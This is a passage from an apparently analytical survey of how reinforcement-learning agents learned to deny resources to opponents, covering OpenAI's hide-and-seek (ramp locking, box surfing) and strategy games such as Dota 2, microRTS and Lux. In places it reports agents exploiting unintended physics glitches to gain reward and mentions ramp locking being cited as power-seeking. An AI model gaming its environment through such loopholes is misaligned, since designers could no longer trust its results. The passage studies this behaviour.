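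After some 270 million more games, the seekers found a way around the locks that the researchers named box surfing. A seeker brings a box to one of the locked ramps, climbs the ramp, steps onto the box and grabs it from above. Agents move by applying force to themselves, and the game lets them hold a box while standing on it, so the seeker and the box slide across the floor together. From the box, the seeker can look over the walls of the fort or jump in.

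Seekers were slow to discover box surfing, perhaps because the sequence is long and most of it earns no reward unless they complete the rest. Another possible reason is that it depends on a quirk of the simulation that has no use earlier in the game, whereas ramp locking reused a familiar skill. The hiders locked the ramps in place but left every spare box movable, so a seeker could still use a ramp at the edge of the arena by bringing a box to it.

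In the last stage, hiders also locked the boxes before building their shelter. Locking a box that forms part of a wall helps secure the fort, but locking the leftover boxes is pure denial by the test used earlier, since a hider alone in the arena would have no reason to lock them. The World Economic Forum (2019) says this was apparently where the agents' strategies stopped developing.

OpenAI describes the sequence as an autocurriculum, a series of lessons that the learners create for one another. Each successful tactic gave the other side a new problem. The researchers had not planned these lessons, but they could have foreseen some of them, including ramp locking, which later writers would cite as an example of power-seeking. Quanta Magazine reports that the first four stages did not surprise the team, who suspected after ramp locking that the agents had nothing left to learn. The team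 was surprised when the agents went on to discover box surfing.

### Two counts for the same stage

Hiders began locking ramps after about 110 million games, according to the stage counts (25 + 75 + 10). Baker and colleagues also state that agents with the default settings took 132.3 million games to reach ramp defence, about 22 million more. The stage counts are rounded figures for when each behaviour appeared in training. The larger figure is a count of the games needed to reach the fourth stage, made to compare training at different scales. The gap could arise because hiders began locking ramps at 110 million games but needed another 20 million to do it reliably, or because one training run reached the stage earlier than another.

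Press accounts add some confusion about the timing. Engadget's *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek* places the defence against ramps at around 85 million games, apparently by treating the 75 million games before ramp use as a running total and adding 10 million. One account puts box surfing at 380 million games and another at "almost 390 million", a negligible difference.

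Benson, in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*, reports nearly 500 million games in five days, with around 4,000 running at once, or a game every three and a half seconds in each of the 4,000 slots. At that rate, ramp defence emerged a little over a day into training, after 132.3 million games, or almost 32 billion steps of play. The search for this rule was enormous, but the finished rule takes very little computation to use, since each move requires one pass through a small network.

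### What a locked ramp is worth

The reward gives no points for locking a ramp, but its value to the hiders follows from the scoring rule. Suppose that seekers break into a fort after b scoring steps and keep the hiders in view from then on. The hiders earn +1 for b steps and −1 for the remaining 144 − b, so their return, leaving out discounting, is

b − (144 − b) = 2b − 144

Hiders earn +144 if no seeker ever enters their fort. If the seekers get in after 60 steps, the hiders end with 60 − 84 = −24. When locking the ramp decides which of these happens, it raises the hiders' score by 144 − (−24) = 168 points and lowers the seekers' score by the same amount.

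In general, preventing the break-in gains the hiders 2(144 − b) points, which depends entirely on what the seekers can do. Against seekers who never climb, b is 144 and locking the ramps gains nothing, as in the second stage. Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that seekers who surf on boxes can get past the locked ramps but need 100 scoring steps to do it. The hiders then earn 56 points. Locking the ramps still gains them 80 points over a break-in at step 60, and locking the boxes too would gain the other 88.

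In the apple games, an agent that attacked gave up apples it could have picked in the meantime. Hiders give up no points during the preparation phase, because no one can score then, but their time is limited. If a trip to the ramps delays the fort by k scoring steps, and the hiders are in full view until they finish, they lose 2k points. In the example where the lock is worth 168 points, the trip is worthwhile if the delay is under 84 steps, which is more than half of the scoring period. Even a clumsy, slow ramp defence would therefore have been better than none, so training could start from a poor version and improve it.

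Discounting lowers these values somewhat. If the hider locks the ramp 50 steps before scoring begins, the outcomes with and without the lock are identical until the 61st scoring step, 110 steps after the lock. At the discount factor that Baker and colleagues used, 0.998, the 168 points are worth about 124 at the moment of locking. At 0.99 they would be worth about 38, and at 0.9 about 0.0002, far too little to learn from.

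### How that value reaches the preparation phase

A discount factor close to 1 makes the lock worth learning, but the training still has to connect it with rewards that arrive more than a hundred steps later. Many other actions happen in between, by as many as six agents. The critic makes the connection through the surprise at each step, which is the difference between what the critic predicted and what it predicts one step later, plus any reward:

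δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

V(s) is the critic's estimate of the return from state s. The training method, generalized advantage estimation, adds up the surprises that follow an action and gives less weight to later ones:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The setting λ is between 0 and 1. At the common value of 0.95, with γ at 0.998, a surprise 110 steps after the action has a weight of only about 0.3%, so the points that the lock eventually saves add little to its advantage directly. Almost all the credit must come from a jump in the critic's estimate at about the time of the lock.

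The critic learns to make that jump by working backwards from the scoring steps. It first learns that hiders do badly once a seeker is inside the fort, because the −1s follow immediately. A seeker pushing a ramp towards the wall tends to lead to that state, so the critic next lowers its estimate for states where this is happening. It then lowers its estimates for states with a loose ramp, first at the start of the scoring period and later in the preparation phase. The entry for shutting the gate rose in the same way in the two-move example, but a network also applies what it learns in one arena to similar ones.

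Take a hider beside a ramp, near the end of the preparation phase and with its last chance to lock it. Ignore discounting, and suppose the critic has learned the two values from the example, 144 if the ramp is locked and −24 if it stays loose. If the hider locks the ramp with probability p, the average return from this state is

144p − 24(1 − p) = 168p − 24

When the hider locks the ramp, the surprise is 144 minus this average, or 168(1 − p). When it leaves the ramp loose, the surprise is −168p. A hider that locks the ramp 1% of the time gets a surprise of about +166 when it does, which makes locking more probable. At 50%, locking gives +84. At 90%, it gives only about +17, while leaving the ramp loose gives about −151. The signal in favour of locking therefore shrinks as locking becomes more frequent, and what remains is mainly a correction for leaving the ramp loose.

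The hider first has to drag the ramp away from the fort, and it learns to do this by the same process. Each step towards a harmless spot makes a successful lock more likely, so a good critic's estimate rises a little and the step gains some credit. By the end of training, the policy can favour a whole chain of actions that earned no points themselves.

All of this happens during training. A trained hider that locks a ramp does not recalculate the 168 points unless its policy has learned to do something similar. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, raised a related doubt in Quanta Magazine, asking whether the goal of such work is to fit agents to one niche, as evolution can, or to reproduce the ability of humans and other higher animals to solve unfamiliar problems on the spot.

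### Dividing the work

Ninety-six steps give a hider little time to deal with two ramps and also close up a room. The World Economic Forum says one hider prepared the fort while the other went after the ramps, because there was often no time for both to go. Engadget mentions that hiders passed boxes to one another to block the exits faster.

The hiders all receive the same reward, so it is not obvious how they could learn to divide the work. When one hider locks a ramp and the critic's estimate jumps, a teammate who was spinning in a corner gets credit too. Over millions of games, this accidental credit cancels out because spinning in corners is as common in games where no one locks the ramp, while useful actions keep their credit. The hiders also run the same network, so the division of work has to depend on what each of them sees and remembers, such as which ramp is closer or whether a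 teammate is already carrying a box.

### Pushing ramps out of the arena

Hiders also found a way to deny seekers the ramps without locking them. OpenAI writes that agents often exploit the environment or the physics engine "in an unintended way". Packt Hub lists cases from this project, including one in which hiders used the way the simulation handled contact between objects to remove ramps from the play area. Benson, who interviewed Baker, adds that they pushed the ramps through the outside walls at certain angles. Engadget also says that this got rid of the ramps for good.

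Putting ramps outside the walls is a purer case of denial than locking them. Hiders can unlock their own ramp and use it later, but neither team can use a ramp outside the walls. Once both ramps are gone, seekers also can't box surf, because they need a ramp to get onto a box. The designers deliberately gave the agents the ability to lock objects, but made this second method possible by accident. Training reinforces both methods in the same way, because it depends only on reward, and hiders earn more when the ramps are out of reach.

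It is unclear from the accounts how often hiders threw ramps away, and the behavior is not among the six stages. It was probably either rare or hard to perform, since hiders that could reliably throw away both ramps would have had little need to lock them. The episode shows that training can produce an unplanned way to deny resources, but the evidence that hiders came to deny ramps routinely comes from the locking.

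Two of the other exploits on Packt Hub's list also involve objects. Seekers learned to run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launch themselves upwards. When there was no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders in rare cases took a box and ran away with it endlessly. The penalty Baker and colleagues settled on applied only to agents that strayed too far, so a hider could push a ramp out through the wall without losing a point as long as the hider stayed close to the arena.

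## What the locking depended on and whether it carried over

Baker and colleagues changed different parts of the hide-and-seek set-up and repeated the training to find out which parts mattered. Some changes slowed the agents' learning, and others stopped the hiders from ever learning to defend the ramps.

### When ramp defence failed to appear

The batch size is the amount of play that training averages over before each adjustment to the network. The default was 64,000 short stretches of play, each ten steps long. The agents needed about as many games to reach ramp defence with 32,000 as with the default, but training never converged with 16,000 or 8,000.

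An invented example suggests why a smaller batch could prevent learning rather than just slow it. Suppose that, early on, a hider moves a ramp somewhere useful in one stretch of play out of 2,000. A batch of 64,000 stretches then holds about 32 examples, and a batch of 8,000 holds four. Everything else in the batch, such as lucky escapes and seekers' mistakes, adds noise, which shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples when averaged. Cutting the batch from 64,000 to 16,000 doubles the noise, and cutting it to 8,000 nearly triples it. At some point, chance events affect each adjustment more than the ramp examples do, and playing more games doesn't help if every batch pushes the policy in a different direction.

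Locking also depended on the critic, which normally receives more information about the arena than the agents do. When Baker and colleagues restricted it to the agent's own observations, the agents never got past the stage where seekers use ramps with the same amount of computation, though more computation might still have got them to ramp defence. Nearly all the credit for locking comes from a jump in the critic's estimate, and a critic that receives no information about whether a distant ramp is loose has much less evidence for that estimate.

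The arenas also had to vary. When team sizes, boxes, starting positions and walls changed from game to game, the agents went through all six stages. As Baker and colleagues removed this variety, the number of stages fell, eventually to two. At that point the seekers never began to climb ramps, so the hiders had no reason to lock them. Sometimes the hiders learned a simpler trick, running away while holding a box as a movable shield. In an arena that hardly changes, a memorised routine may be good enough, and agents have little reason to learn anything more general.

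Finally, giving each agent its own lock, instead of one shared by the team, drastically increased the experience needed, and changing the minimum number of long boxes could do the same. Individual locks are probably harder to learn with because a hider cannot undo a teammate's mistakes. Agents that are still acting almost at random keep locking objects in bad places, and with individual locks a badly placed box stays there until the same agent happens to unlock it. The perfect, team-owned lock therefore both made denial possible and greatly reduced the experience needed to discover it.

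### A cheap rule that was expensive to find

The agents took about 32 billion steps of play to learn ramp defence, which a trained hider carries out in 96 steps. The training took this long partly because of the problem itself and partly because of the training method, and later work helps to separate the two.

Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *SRL*, rebuilt the training on a new distributed system. It reached the same quality of solution as OpenAI's system up to five times faster in wall-clock time, because it used the hardware better. The last stage they list is hiders locking the ramps. This replication is the best evidence that ramp locking was not a fluke of OpenAI's software, although it was not fully independent, since Yi Wu worked on both projects. They also trained agents on a harder version of the game, using more than 15,000 processor cores.

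Chen, Xu and colleagues, again including Wu, reduced the amount of play needed for training in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023). They illustrate the method with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player earns a point only by winning n rounds in a row, and any draw or loss ends the game. Under random play, the first player wins ten rounds in a row about once in 59,000 games, so the agents almost never see a reward to learn from. If training starts at the last round instead, the first player wins a third of the time. Once the agents know what the last round is worth, they can learn the ninth, then the eighth, and so on. The experience required then grows in proportion to n rather than 3ⁿ.

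Hide-and-seek has no numbered rounds to work back through, so the method has to choose useful starting points from positions the agents have already visited. It gives each position s a weight:

w(s) = α·(average change in V(s))² + variance of V(s)

The first term is large where the estimated value has changed a lot since the last check, which suggests that the agents are still learning there. The second is large where the two sides' estimates do not sum to zero, as they should in a zero-sum game. The parameter α balances the two terms. For instance, while hiders were learning to build forts, positions with a hider already near a box received high weights, and training often restarted from them.

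On a small version of the game with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp, Chen and colleagues saw all four stages emerge, including ramp defence, with half as many samples as ordinary self-play needed. They did not add a reward for touching the ramp. The hiders still had to discover what to do with it, but they spent less time in positions where there was little to learn.

Computing time may soon matter even less. Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, rewrote the game to run entirely on a graphics processor, where it reached 1.9 million steps per second. They estimate that the 115 billion steps needed to get through every stage would take about a day and a half on a single consumer card. The first forts and ramp use would appear in under four hours, compared with 40 days for OpenAI's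 simulator on a 32-thread processor. These are projections from the simulator's speed and some preliminary training, and the researchers did not train agents through to ramp locking.

*Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (Kamal, Niazi and Afzal, 2023) does not establish that its agents learned faster than OpenAI's. It reports that its hiders learned to build shelters after 2.3 million steps, compared with 25 million for OpenAI's, but OpenAI's figure counts games of 240 steps each, or about 6 billion steps. The tasks also differ. Kamal and colleagues' agents could fly, so the researchers left out ramps as useless, and they rewarded hiders for each door or window they closed. They also made the arena harder over four levels, and without those levels the hiders learned only to run away. Because the game had no ramps, the study provides no evidence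 for or against ramp denial.

### Taking the ramp indoors

Baker and colleagues also used a simpler arena, the quadrant version, with a single room in one corner. Hiders could not lock the ramp there. They learned to carry it into their room before closing themselves in, which left the seekers outside with nothing to climb.

When the hiders cannot lock the ramp, they deny it to the seekers by hoarding it, keeping it in their room although they have no use for it themselves. This works less well than locking. A locked ramp at the edge of the arena stays out of play whatever happens to the fort, while a ramp in the hiders' room is safe only as long as the doorways stay blocked. Carrying it inside also takes up preparation time and floor space. The hiders learned to do it anyway, so denial in hide-and-seek did not depend on being able to lock the ramp. The agents used whichever way of keeping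 it out of the seekers' reach the rules allowed.

In Chen and colleagues' version of this arena, agents could observe whether the box and the ramp were each locked. The ramp defence that emerged there may therefore have involved locking, so "ramp defence" may not refer to the same actions in the two studies.

### Guarding food

In other variants, Baker and colleagues gave the hiders food to collect. The hiders learned to build their forts around it so they could eat without being seen. This is closer to what people usually mean by guarding a resource than anything in the main game, since collecting the food was a goal in itself.

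The behaviour was fragile. When the food moved around within a region, the hiders pursued it if the region's sides were one-fifth of the length of the play area, but ignored it if they were one-quarter. The larger region has 56% more area, but a wall around it has to be only 25% longer. Perhaps the larger region needed more boxes than the hiders could place in time, so that going after the food would have lost them more reward than it gained. Or a fort of that size might have been worthwhile but too hard to find by trial and error. The result alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

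In the food protection game, the hiders had to keep the seekers away from food. The designers expected them to build a fort around it, but the hiders trapped the seekers in a corner instead.

Trapping the seekers keeps them away from all the food, wherever it is, while a fort around the food protects only one patch. The beam in the apple games also worked by taking the rival out of play, but the hiders were not given a weapon and made one from objects meant for building shelters. The designers had given them the goal of protecting the food and the ability to move objects, but had not foreseen that they would trap the seekers.

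Agents needed 7 × 10¹⁰ samples to learn to protect food, or half that when Baker and colleagues removed the penalty for leaving the play area. The penalty had nothing to do with food, but it may have slowed learning by making agents wary of the edges, since a corner is a good place for a trap.

### Five tests of what the agents had learned

Baker and colleagues tested whether agents that had spent hundreds of millions of games moving and locking boxes had learned something general about objects or only how to play hide-and-seek. They trained these agents further on five new tasks that used the same kinds of objects and the same actions. They compared them with a new network trained from scratch and with one first trained on "count-based" exploration, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it has rarely visited.

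| Test | What the agent has to do | Result for agents from hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch boxes disappear behind two walls and predict how many went to one side | Slightly worse than the exploration baseline |
| Lock and return | Find a box among several rooms, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both baselines |
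| Construction from blueprint | Place boxes on marked spots | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a fixed cylinder | Same final score as training from scratch, but slower to reach it |

The last result, for shelter construction, is odd. The task looks more like hide-and-seek than any of the others, but agents that had built forts throughout their training learned it more slowly than agents that had never seen a box.

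Baker and colleagues also tested copies of the policy saved at each of the six stages. Scores that rose from stage to stage would suggest that each new tactic had made the agents generally more capable. Scores did rise on the navigation tests, which depend on memory, but on object counting they rose and then fell. On the two manipulation tests, blueprint and shelter construction, scores were unrelated to the stage, so agents that had learned to lock away ramps were no better at building than agents that had not.

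OpenAI's explanation is that the agents' skills are entangled. A hider can move a box precisely into a gap, since it does so in every game, but its network may have stored that ability together with its usual surroundings, such as walls with doorways and seekers about to be released. Further training would then have to separate the skill from those surroundings, which can take longer than learning it from scratch. Baker and colleagues suspect that on the three tests where pretraining helped, the agents reused their way of perceiving and remembering objects. Success on the other two would have required reusing the skills themselves.

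If ramp locking reflected a general disposition to control objects, and that disposition grew as the agents learned to lock ramps and then every spare box, the later agents should have been quicker to take hold of boxes in a new setting. No such advantage appeared in any of the manipulation scores. On the entangled-skills account, the hiders had something closer to a set of routines for one game, which counts against attributing the locking to a general drive.

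But the tests were poorly suited to detecting such a disposition. Before the new training began, Baker and colleagues reset the last layer of each network, the part that turns the network's internal signals into actions. This could have largely erased a habit of locking whatever is nearby. The tests also measured how quickly agents learned to do what the new task rewarded, and two of the five required the agent to lock boxes. A disposition to lock would show when locking earns nothing. One could test for it by putting an unaltered hider in a room with spare boxes and no seekers, giving it something else to do, and counting how often it locked the boxes anyway. None of the five tests did this. Their results are decent evidence that the building skill transfers badly, but only weak evidence about what the agents would tend to do with objects if left alone.

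In separate zero-shot tests, Baker and colleagues changed the game without training the agents further. The network can take in any number of objects, but the agents generalised only to a limited extent when given more boxes and ramps than they had trained with. Even a hider that fully understood the problem would be expected to do somewhat worse, because more ramps mean more trips in the same 96 steps. The result still suggests that the learned rule covers the range of arenas in which it was rewarded and weakens outside it.

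### Players that arrive with knowledge

All these agents started from randomly initialized networks. *AgentGarten* (2026) revisits the game with a pretrained model that has already learned from its training data what ramps and barriers are for. One hider prepares the arena and then hands over to one seeker. The players see only rendered images, act by writing short Python programs, and after each round of five games write lessons for the next round in a "playbook". The model's weights do not change.

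Hiders were building shelters by the fourth round (within 20 games), and seekers were using ramps by the tenth (within 50). The 2019 agents took about 25 million and 100 million games, respectively. The paper cautions against treating this difference as a ratio of efficiency, because the earlier agents had to discover what objects do from scratch, while the pretrained ones already had ideas from outside the game and mainly had to work out how to carry them out.

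The milestones stop at ramp use, and *AgentGarten* reports no hiders locking or removing a ramp. The run was short, and the set-up may have made these tactics harder to discover. Each side reviews only what it was allowed to see, and the hider finishes its work before the seeker moves. A hider that never sees how the seeker got over the wall has little reason to write "deal with the ramp first" in its playbook. In 2019, the critic saw more than the agents did, which helped them learn despite gaps like this. A pretrained hider might work out what a seeker could do with a ramp without seeing it happen, but there is no sign of this in the published run.

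## Real-time strategy games since 2018, starving the opponent to win

In a real-time strategy game, players gather resources and spend them on the units they fight with, so a player who loses income early has a weaker army later. In hide-and-seek, by contrast, every object was on the map from the start. Commercial games such as StarCraft II and Dota 2 run continuously, without turns. Researchers also use smaller games with a similar economy, including CodeCraft, microRTS and Lux.

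### What a rival's loss is worth

If a worker costs 50 minerals and gathers 50 per minute, a rival who loses one to a raid and takes a minute to replace it loses 100 minerals, half on the new worker and half in missed income. If the rival never replaces it and the game lasts another ten minutes, the missed income alone is 500. When only winning counts and the larger army wins, taking 100 minerals from the rival is as good as gathering 100 more, minus the cost of the raid.

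That equality holds if the difference between the armies decides the game. If their ratio matters, the better choice depends on who is ahead. Winter (2021), in *Mastering Real-Time Strategy Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a comparison of this kind into the reward for CodeCraft, a two-player game in which drones harvest minerals, build more drones and shoot at enemies. Each player has a score S, the total cost of its surviving drones with an adjustment for damage. At each step, the agent's reward is the change in

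2·S_self / (S_self + S_opponent) − 1

Suppose both players have drones worth 20. Building another 5 worth raises this quantity by 0.11, and destroying 5 worth of the rival's raises it by 0.14. For a player ahead 30 to 10, building 5 adds 0.06 and destroying 5 adds 0.21. For a player behind 10 to 30, building 5 adds 0.17 and destroying 5 adds 0.07. This reward therefore favors attacking when ahead and building when behind.

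Minerals in storage do not count towards S, so an agent gains nothing by holding them until it turns them into drones.

### Denying in Dota 2

In Dota 2, each player on a team of five controls a hero, while small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards the enemy base. A hero that lands the killing blow on an enemy creep, known as a last hit, earns gold to spend on items. Players can also kill a weakened creep on their own side before an enemy hero does, which withholds the reward and is known as denying. The purpose of denying is almost entirely to deprive the enemy, because a player with no opponent would only be killing their own soldiers.

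Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how OpenAI trained a team of agents called OpenAI Five. It beat the reigning world champions in April 2019 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. Five copies of one recurrent network controlled the five heroes. The network learned through self-play and PPO, the same method as in hide-and-seek, but with a much more detailed reward:

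| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 |
| Spending one unit of gold on items without using the courier, a delivery unit | 0.0006 |
| Last hit | −0.16 |
| Deny | 0.15 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 |
| Own hero's death | −1 |
| Winning the game | 5 for every hero on the team |

OpenAI Five's designers rewarded denying directly, at the same rate as gaining 25 units of gold, so any denying by OpenAI Five is not evidence that agents discover the tactic unprompted. A last hit has a negative entry of −0.16 but still earns about 0.4 in total, because it also brings gold and experience, which the reward counts separately. The negative entry for killing a hero works the same way.

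The agents would have had a reason to deny even without the 0.15 bonus. Berner and colleagues made the rewards zero-sum by subtracting the enemies' average reward from each hero's. When one of five enemy heroes earns 0.4 for a last hit, each opposing hero therefore loses 0.08, or 0.4 across the team. If a hero denies a creep that an enemy was certain to kill, its team avoids that loss and gains the bonus, for a total of about 0.55, ignoring any experience the enemy still receives. Only about a quarter of that total comes from the bonus, and the rest comes from depriving the enemy of the last hit.

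A hero sees less of that team total if it learns only from its own reward. OpenAI controlled this with a setting called team spirit, τ, which mixed each hero's own reward ρᵢ with the team average ρ̄:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

At τ = 0, a hero that denies the creep gains a 0.15 bonus and avoids a 0.08 loss, so the bonus makes up about two-thirds of its incentive. Training began at τ = 0.3, which made it easier for each hero to learn from its own actions, and ended at τ = 1, where all heroes shared the team's rewards equally.

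The shaped reward and the win rate did not always rise together. Berner and colleagues found that when they set one group of 128 learned numbers in OpenAI Five's network to zero, the agent won about 55% of games against the unaltered version. Its shaped reward stayed roughly the same, which may be why training had missed the improvement. They also say the reward probably influenced the agent's style of play.

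A smaller experiment that rewarded agents only for the final result offers a better chance of finding unprompted denial, but the researchers did not report whether these agents denied creeps. The agents reached a rating of 155, compared with 100 for a scripted opponent, on a scale where a gap of about 8.3 means winning 80% of games. They learned much more slowly than agents with the shaped reward. After watching the games, the researchers judged that the agents were weaker early in the game but had learned to coordinate fights near the end.

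### Buying and saving by script

OpenAI Five used a script, rather than its network, to buy items. The script bought each hero's lasting items in a fixed order, with random changes during training, and chose which items to keep ready for use. Until a certain point in the game, it also replaced consumables, such as healing items, when the hero used them up.

Some saving was probably scripted too. A dead hero can pay gold to return to the game at once, which is called buyback, so players have a reason to keep some gold in reserve. Berner and colleagues credit Adam Michalik with a "buyback saving strategy" in their acknowledgments, but they do not explain how it worked. A script also decided when to buy back until December 2018, about halfway through training, when the researchers gave the network control of this decision. They made the change gradually because, when they tried to make it all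 at once, the network used buyback worse than the script had, and the agents began adapting their whole strategy to games full of bad buybacks.

A reserve of gold in one of OpenAI Five's games is poor evidence of learned hoarding, because a script chose which item a hero would buy next. The network could influence only the hero's earnings and when it shopped, not that choice.

### Fighting, gathering and spending

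Early in training, OpenAI Five favoured large group fights over accumulating resources for later. It either gained an advantage and won in under 20 minutes or fell behind and lost slowly, often after more than 45. The agents received reward for every unit of gold, but winning fights also brings gold, so the reward did not clearly favour gathering resources without fighting.

At one stage all five heroes tended to stay together on one of the three paths across the map, giving up the resources on the other two. The researchers then assigned heroes to paths and penalised them by 0.15 for each second in the wrong place. In a later test the assignments brought little benefit, so the agents might have learned to spread out anyway.

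As they improved, the agents began concentrating resources in their strongest heroes, as human teams do. They pressed their advantage in group fights when well ahead, and avoided fights to gather resources when behind. The CodeCraft formula favours this pattern, although OpenAI Five's reward used a difference rather than a ratio. The agents may have avoided fights when behind simply because attacking then lost too many games.

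The designers did not directly reward concentrating resources, but they made it easier to learn. With team spirit at 1, a hero that left gold for a stronger teammate lost no reward. The shopping script also helped. It followed human custom by having the heroes predicted to finish the game poorest buy items for the whole team.

The final agent used up resources more readily than human players, who tend to save them for a better opportunity. It was also quicker to use abilities that take a long time to recharge. A general tendency to hoard would have produced the opposite, especially since the reward slightly penalized using mana, the energy that many abilities consume.

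This is only modest evidence, because it comes from human players' impressions rather than counts of items used and saved. The scripts also gave the agents less reason to save items, because a hero that drank a healing potion would often receive a new one without having to decide to buy it. Holding gold brought no extra reward either, since the agents kept the reward for gaining gold after spending it.

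### How far ahead rewards count

Saving pays off late, so the discount factor affects whether agents can learn it, as it affected shooting in the apple games. Berner and colleagues converted the discount factor into a length of game time, which they called the horizon:

H = T / (1 − γ)

T is the time between decisions, here 0.133 seconds. The formula comes from the discounted return, where the weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ). This is the same total weight as counting 1/(1 − γ) steps in full and ignoring all later ones. Multiplying by T converts steps to seconds.

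A horizon of 180 seconds requires a discount factor γ of about 0.9993. If a hero gathers gold for six minutes and then wins a fight because of it, the reward for the fight counts for about 14% of its full value when the gathering begins. With a 12-minute horizon, it counts for 61%.

To test whether a longer horizon helped, the researchers took an agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continued its training at several others. Its win rate against the original agent rose with the horizon, up to the longest ones tried, between 6 and 12 minutes, though the gains shrank at the long end. The researchers started from a skilled agent because they did not expect a beginner to make use of such distant rewards.

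A second full training run, called Rerun, suggests that the longest horizons were unnecessary. OpenAI Five's horizon reached 840 seconds, but Rerun's stopped at 360, and Rerun still won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. The researchers measured wins but not reserves, so neither result shows that a longer horizon made agents save more.

Discounting also gives agents a slight reason to use resources early. At a horizon of 840 seconds, a benefit delayed by one minute keeps about 93% of its value. OpenAI also multiplied all rewards except the one for winning by 0.6 for every ten minutes played, which reduces them by another 5% per minute. Together, these effects reduce a benefit's value by about 12% when an agent waits a minute, so a clearly better opportunity would still have been worth waiting for.

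### Attacking early in CodeCraft and microRTS

The preference for fighting over saving also appeared in smaller games. Winter found that almost all trained CodeCraft agents attacked immediately instead of investing in their economy. They saved only briefly at the start, often until they had enough minerals for a fast armed drone, which they sent to scout and control the centre of the map. Their reward counted both harvesting and armed drones at full cost, so it did not penalise building an economy.

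Winter's two possible explanations are that training failed to find slower strategies, or that CodeCraft is badly balanced and slower strategies lose. A short horizon is unlikely to be the cause, because the agents acted six times per second with γ at 0.999, which gives a horizon of 167 seconds in a game that lasts up to five minutes. The learned agents won 90% to 98% of their games against Replicator, a scripted player that builds harvesters first. This supports the idea that investing is a weak strategy, but Replicator also handled its units clumsily because its author had tuned it to act ten times as often.

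*A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS* (Goodfriend, 2024) describes RAISocketAI, which in 2023 became the first deep reinforcement learning agent to win the annual competition for microRTS, a simplified two-player strategy game used in research. On most maps, a strong strategy is to send fighters and surplus workers at the enemy as soon as possible. The largest map seems to reward building up forces first, and the agent struggled to learn this. In tests on that map, it won 98% of its games against a simple bot that rushes with workers but none against three stronger bots.

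Later, Goodfriend trained a network to copy Mayari, the scripted player that had won in 2021. On the largest map, the copy won 40% of its games against Mayari and 20% against CoacAI, the 2020 winner. After further reinforcement learning with a reward only for winning, its win rates fell to 5% and zero. The copy may have partly learned to wait before attacking, as the map requires, and then lost this behavior in the further training. The win rates cannot confirm this because they do not show how large a force either network built before attacking.

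The competition also included a small map where a wall of resources separates the players. An agent could leave the wall in place for protection or harvest it and open a path to the enemy. RAISocketAI won 98% of its test games there, but Goodfriend did not measure what the agent did with the wall, or any other blocking or guarding.

### AlphaStar and human replays

DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, AlphaStar, reached grandmaster level. According to Goodfriend, DeepMind first trained networks to imitate replays of players in the top quarter of the rankings. Imitation alone put them in the top 16% of human players. DeepMind then used reinforcement learning to train many agents in parallel, in a league where they faced different opponents. Some were trained to beat particular members of the league, which kept a single narrow strategy from taking over.

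Human play also influenced the league stage. Berner and colleagues explain that AlphaStar handled decisions such as build order (the sequence in which a player constructs buildings and units) by conditioning on statistics from human replays during training. OpenAI had used a script for the similar problem of buying items.

Because AlphaStar first learned by imitating human replays, it is poor evidence about spontaneous resource denial. Human StarCraft players raid workers to damage an opponent's income, and they sometimes train more workers than a base can use, so that they have spares if some die or they open a new base. An agent could have copied both habits from the replays. To attribute either habit to league training, researchers would have to show that it was rare in agents trained only on replays and became common during league training. Even then, league training might only have strengthened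 a habit that was already there.

### Walls, trees and fuel in Lux

Lux provides clearer examples of tactics that nobody demonstrated to the agents. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained agents to play this two-team game on a square grid in *Emergent Collective Intelligence from Massive-Agent Cooperation and Competition*. (They are a separate group from the Chen and colleagues who sped up hide-and-seek training.) Workers gather wood, coal and uranium, turn them into fuel and build city tiles. A game has 360 turns, in nine cycles of 30 day turns and 10 night turns. At night, a city burns fuel and disappears if it runs out. The team with the most city tiles at the end wins.

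A worker cannot enter an enemy city tile, or a square occupied by another worker unless that square is in one of its own cities. The rules therefore let any worker or building act as a barrier, much as the rules of hide-and-seek supplied a perfect lock, but the agents still had to learn where to put the barriers.

Chen and colleagues argue that group strategies emerged from individual decisions without an explicit mechanism for coordination. However, a single network took the whole map as input and chose an action for every worker and city tile, so the behaviour is closer to one player moving many pieces than to separate agents learning to cooperate.

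In the first of three training phases, agents earned rewards for building units and city tiles, doing research and adding fuel. In the second, they received a reward only at the end of each game, equal to the square root of the difference in city tiles, positive for the winner and negative for the loser. In the third, they received 1 for winning and −1 for losing. The discount factor γ was 1 in the last two phases, so the final reward counted in full even for moves made on the first turn.

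The early rewards were essential. Agents trained only on winning and losing won almost no games against Toad Brigade, the learned agent that had won the first Lux competition, while agents that went through all three phases won over 90%. Goodfriend notes that Toad Brigade had also moved from shaped rewards to rewards for winning. In the competition's second season, which had different game rules, a hand-coded agent won and the best learning agent came fourth.

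#### Blocking

The most distinctive tactic was a diagonal row of workers, which moved back and forth together and filled gaps when one died. Chen and colleagues describe this as a way to guard territory and limit the enemy's movement. It could work because workers move only up, down, left or right, so they cannot slip diagonally between two workers whose squares touch at a corner. Five workers in a diagonal across a corner of the map can close off 10 squares, compared with at most 6 if they stand in straight lines along two sides of a rectangle.

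The researchers counted how often five or more workers stood in a diagonal row, and the number generally rose during training. This is good evidence that the agents learned the formation. The researchers did not measure how far enemy workers could travel or how much they gathered with and without it, so the counts don't show how much it hurt the enemy. Pictures from two games against Toad Brigade illustrate the blocking.

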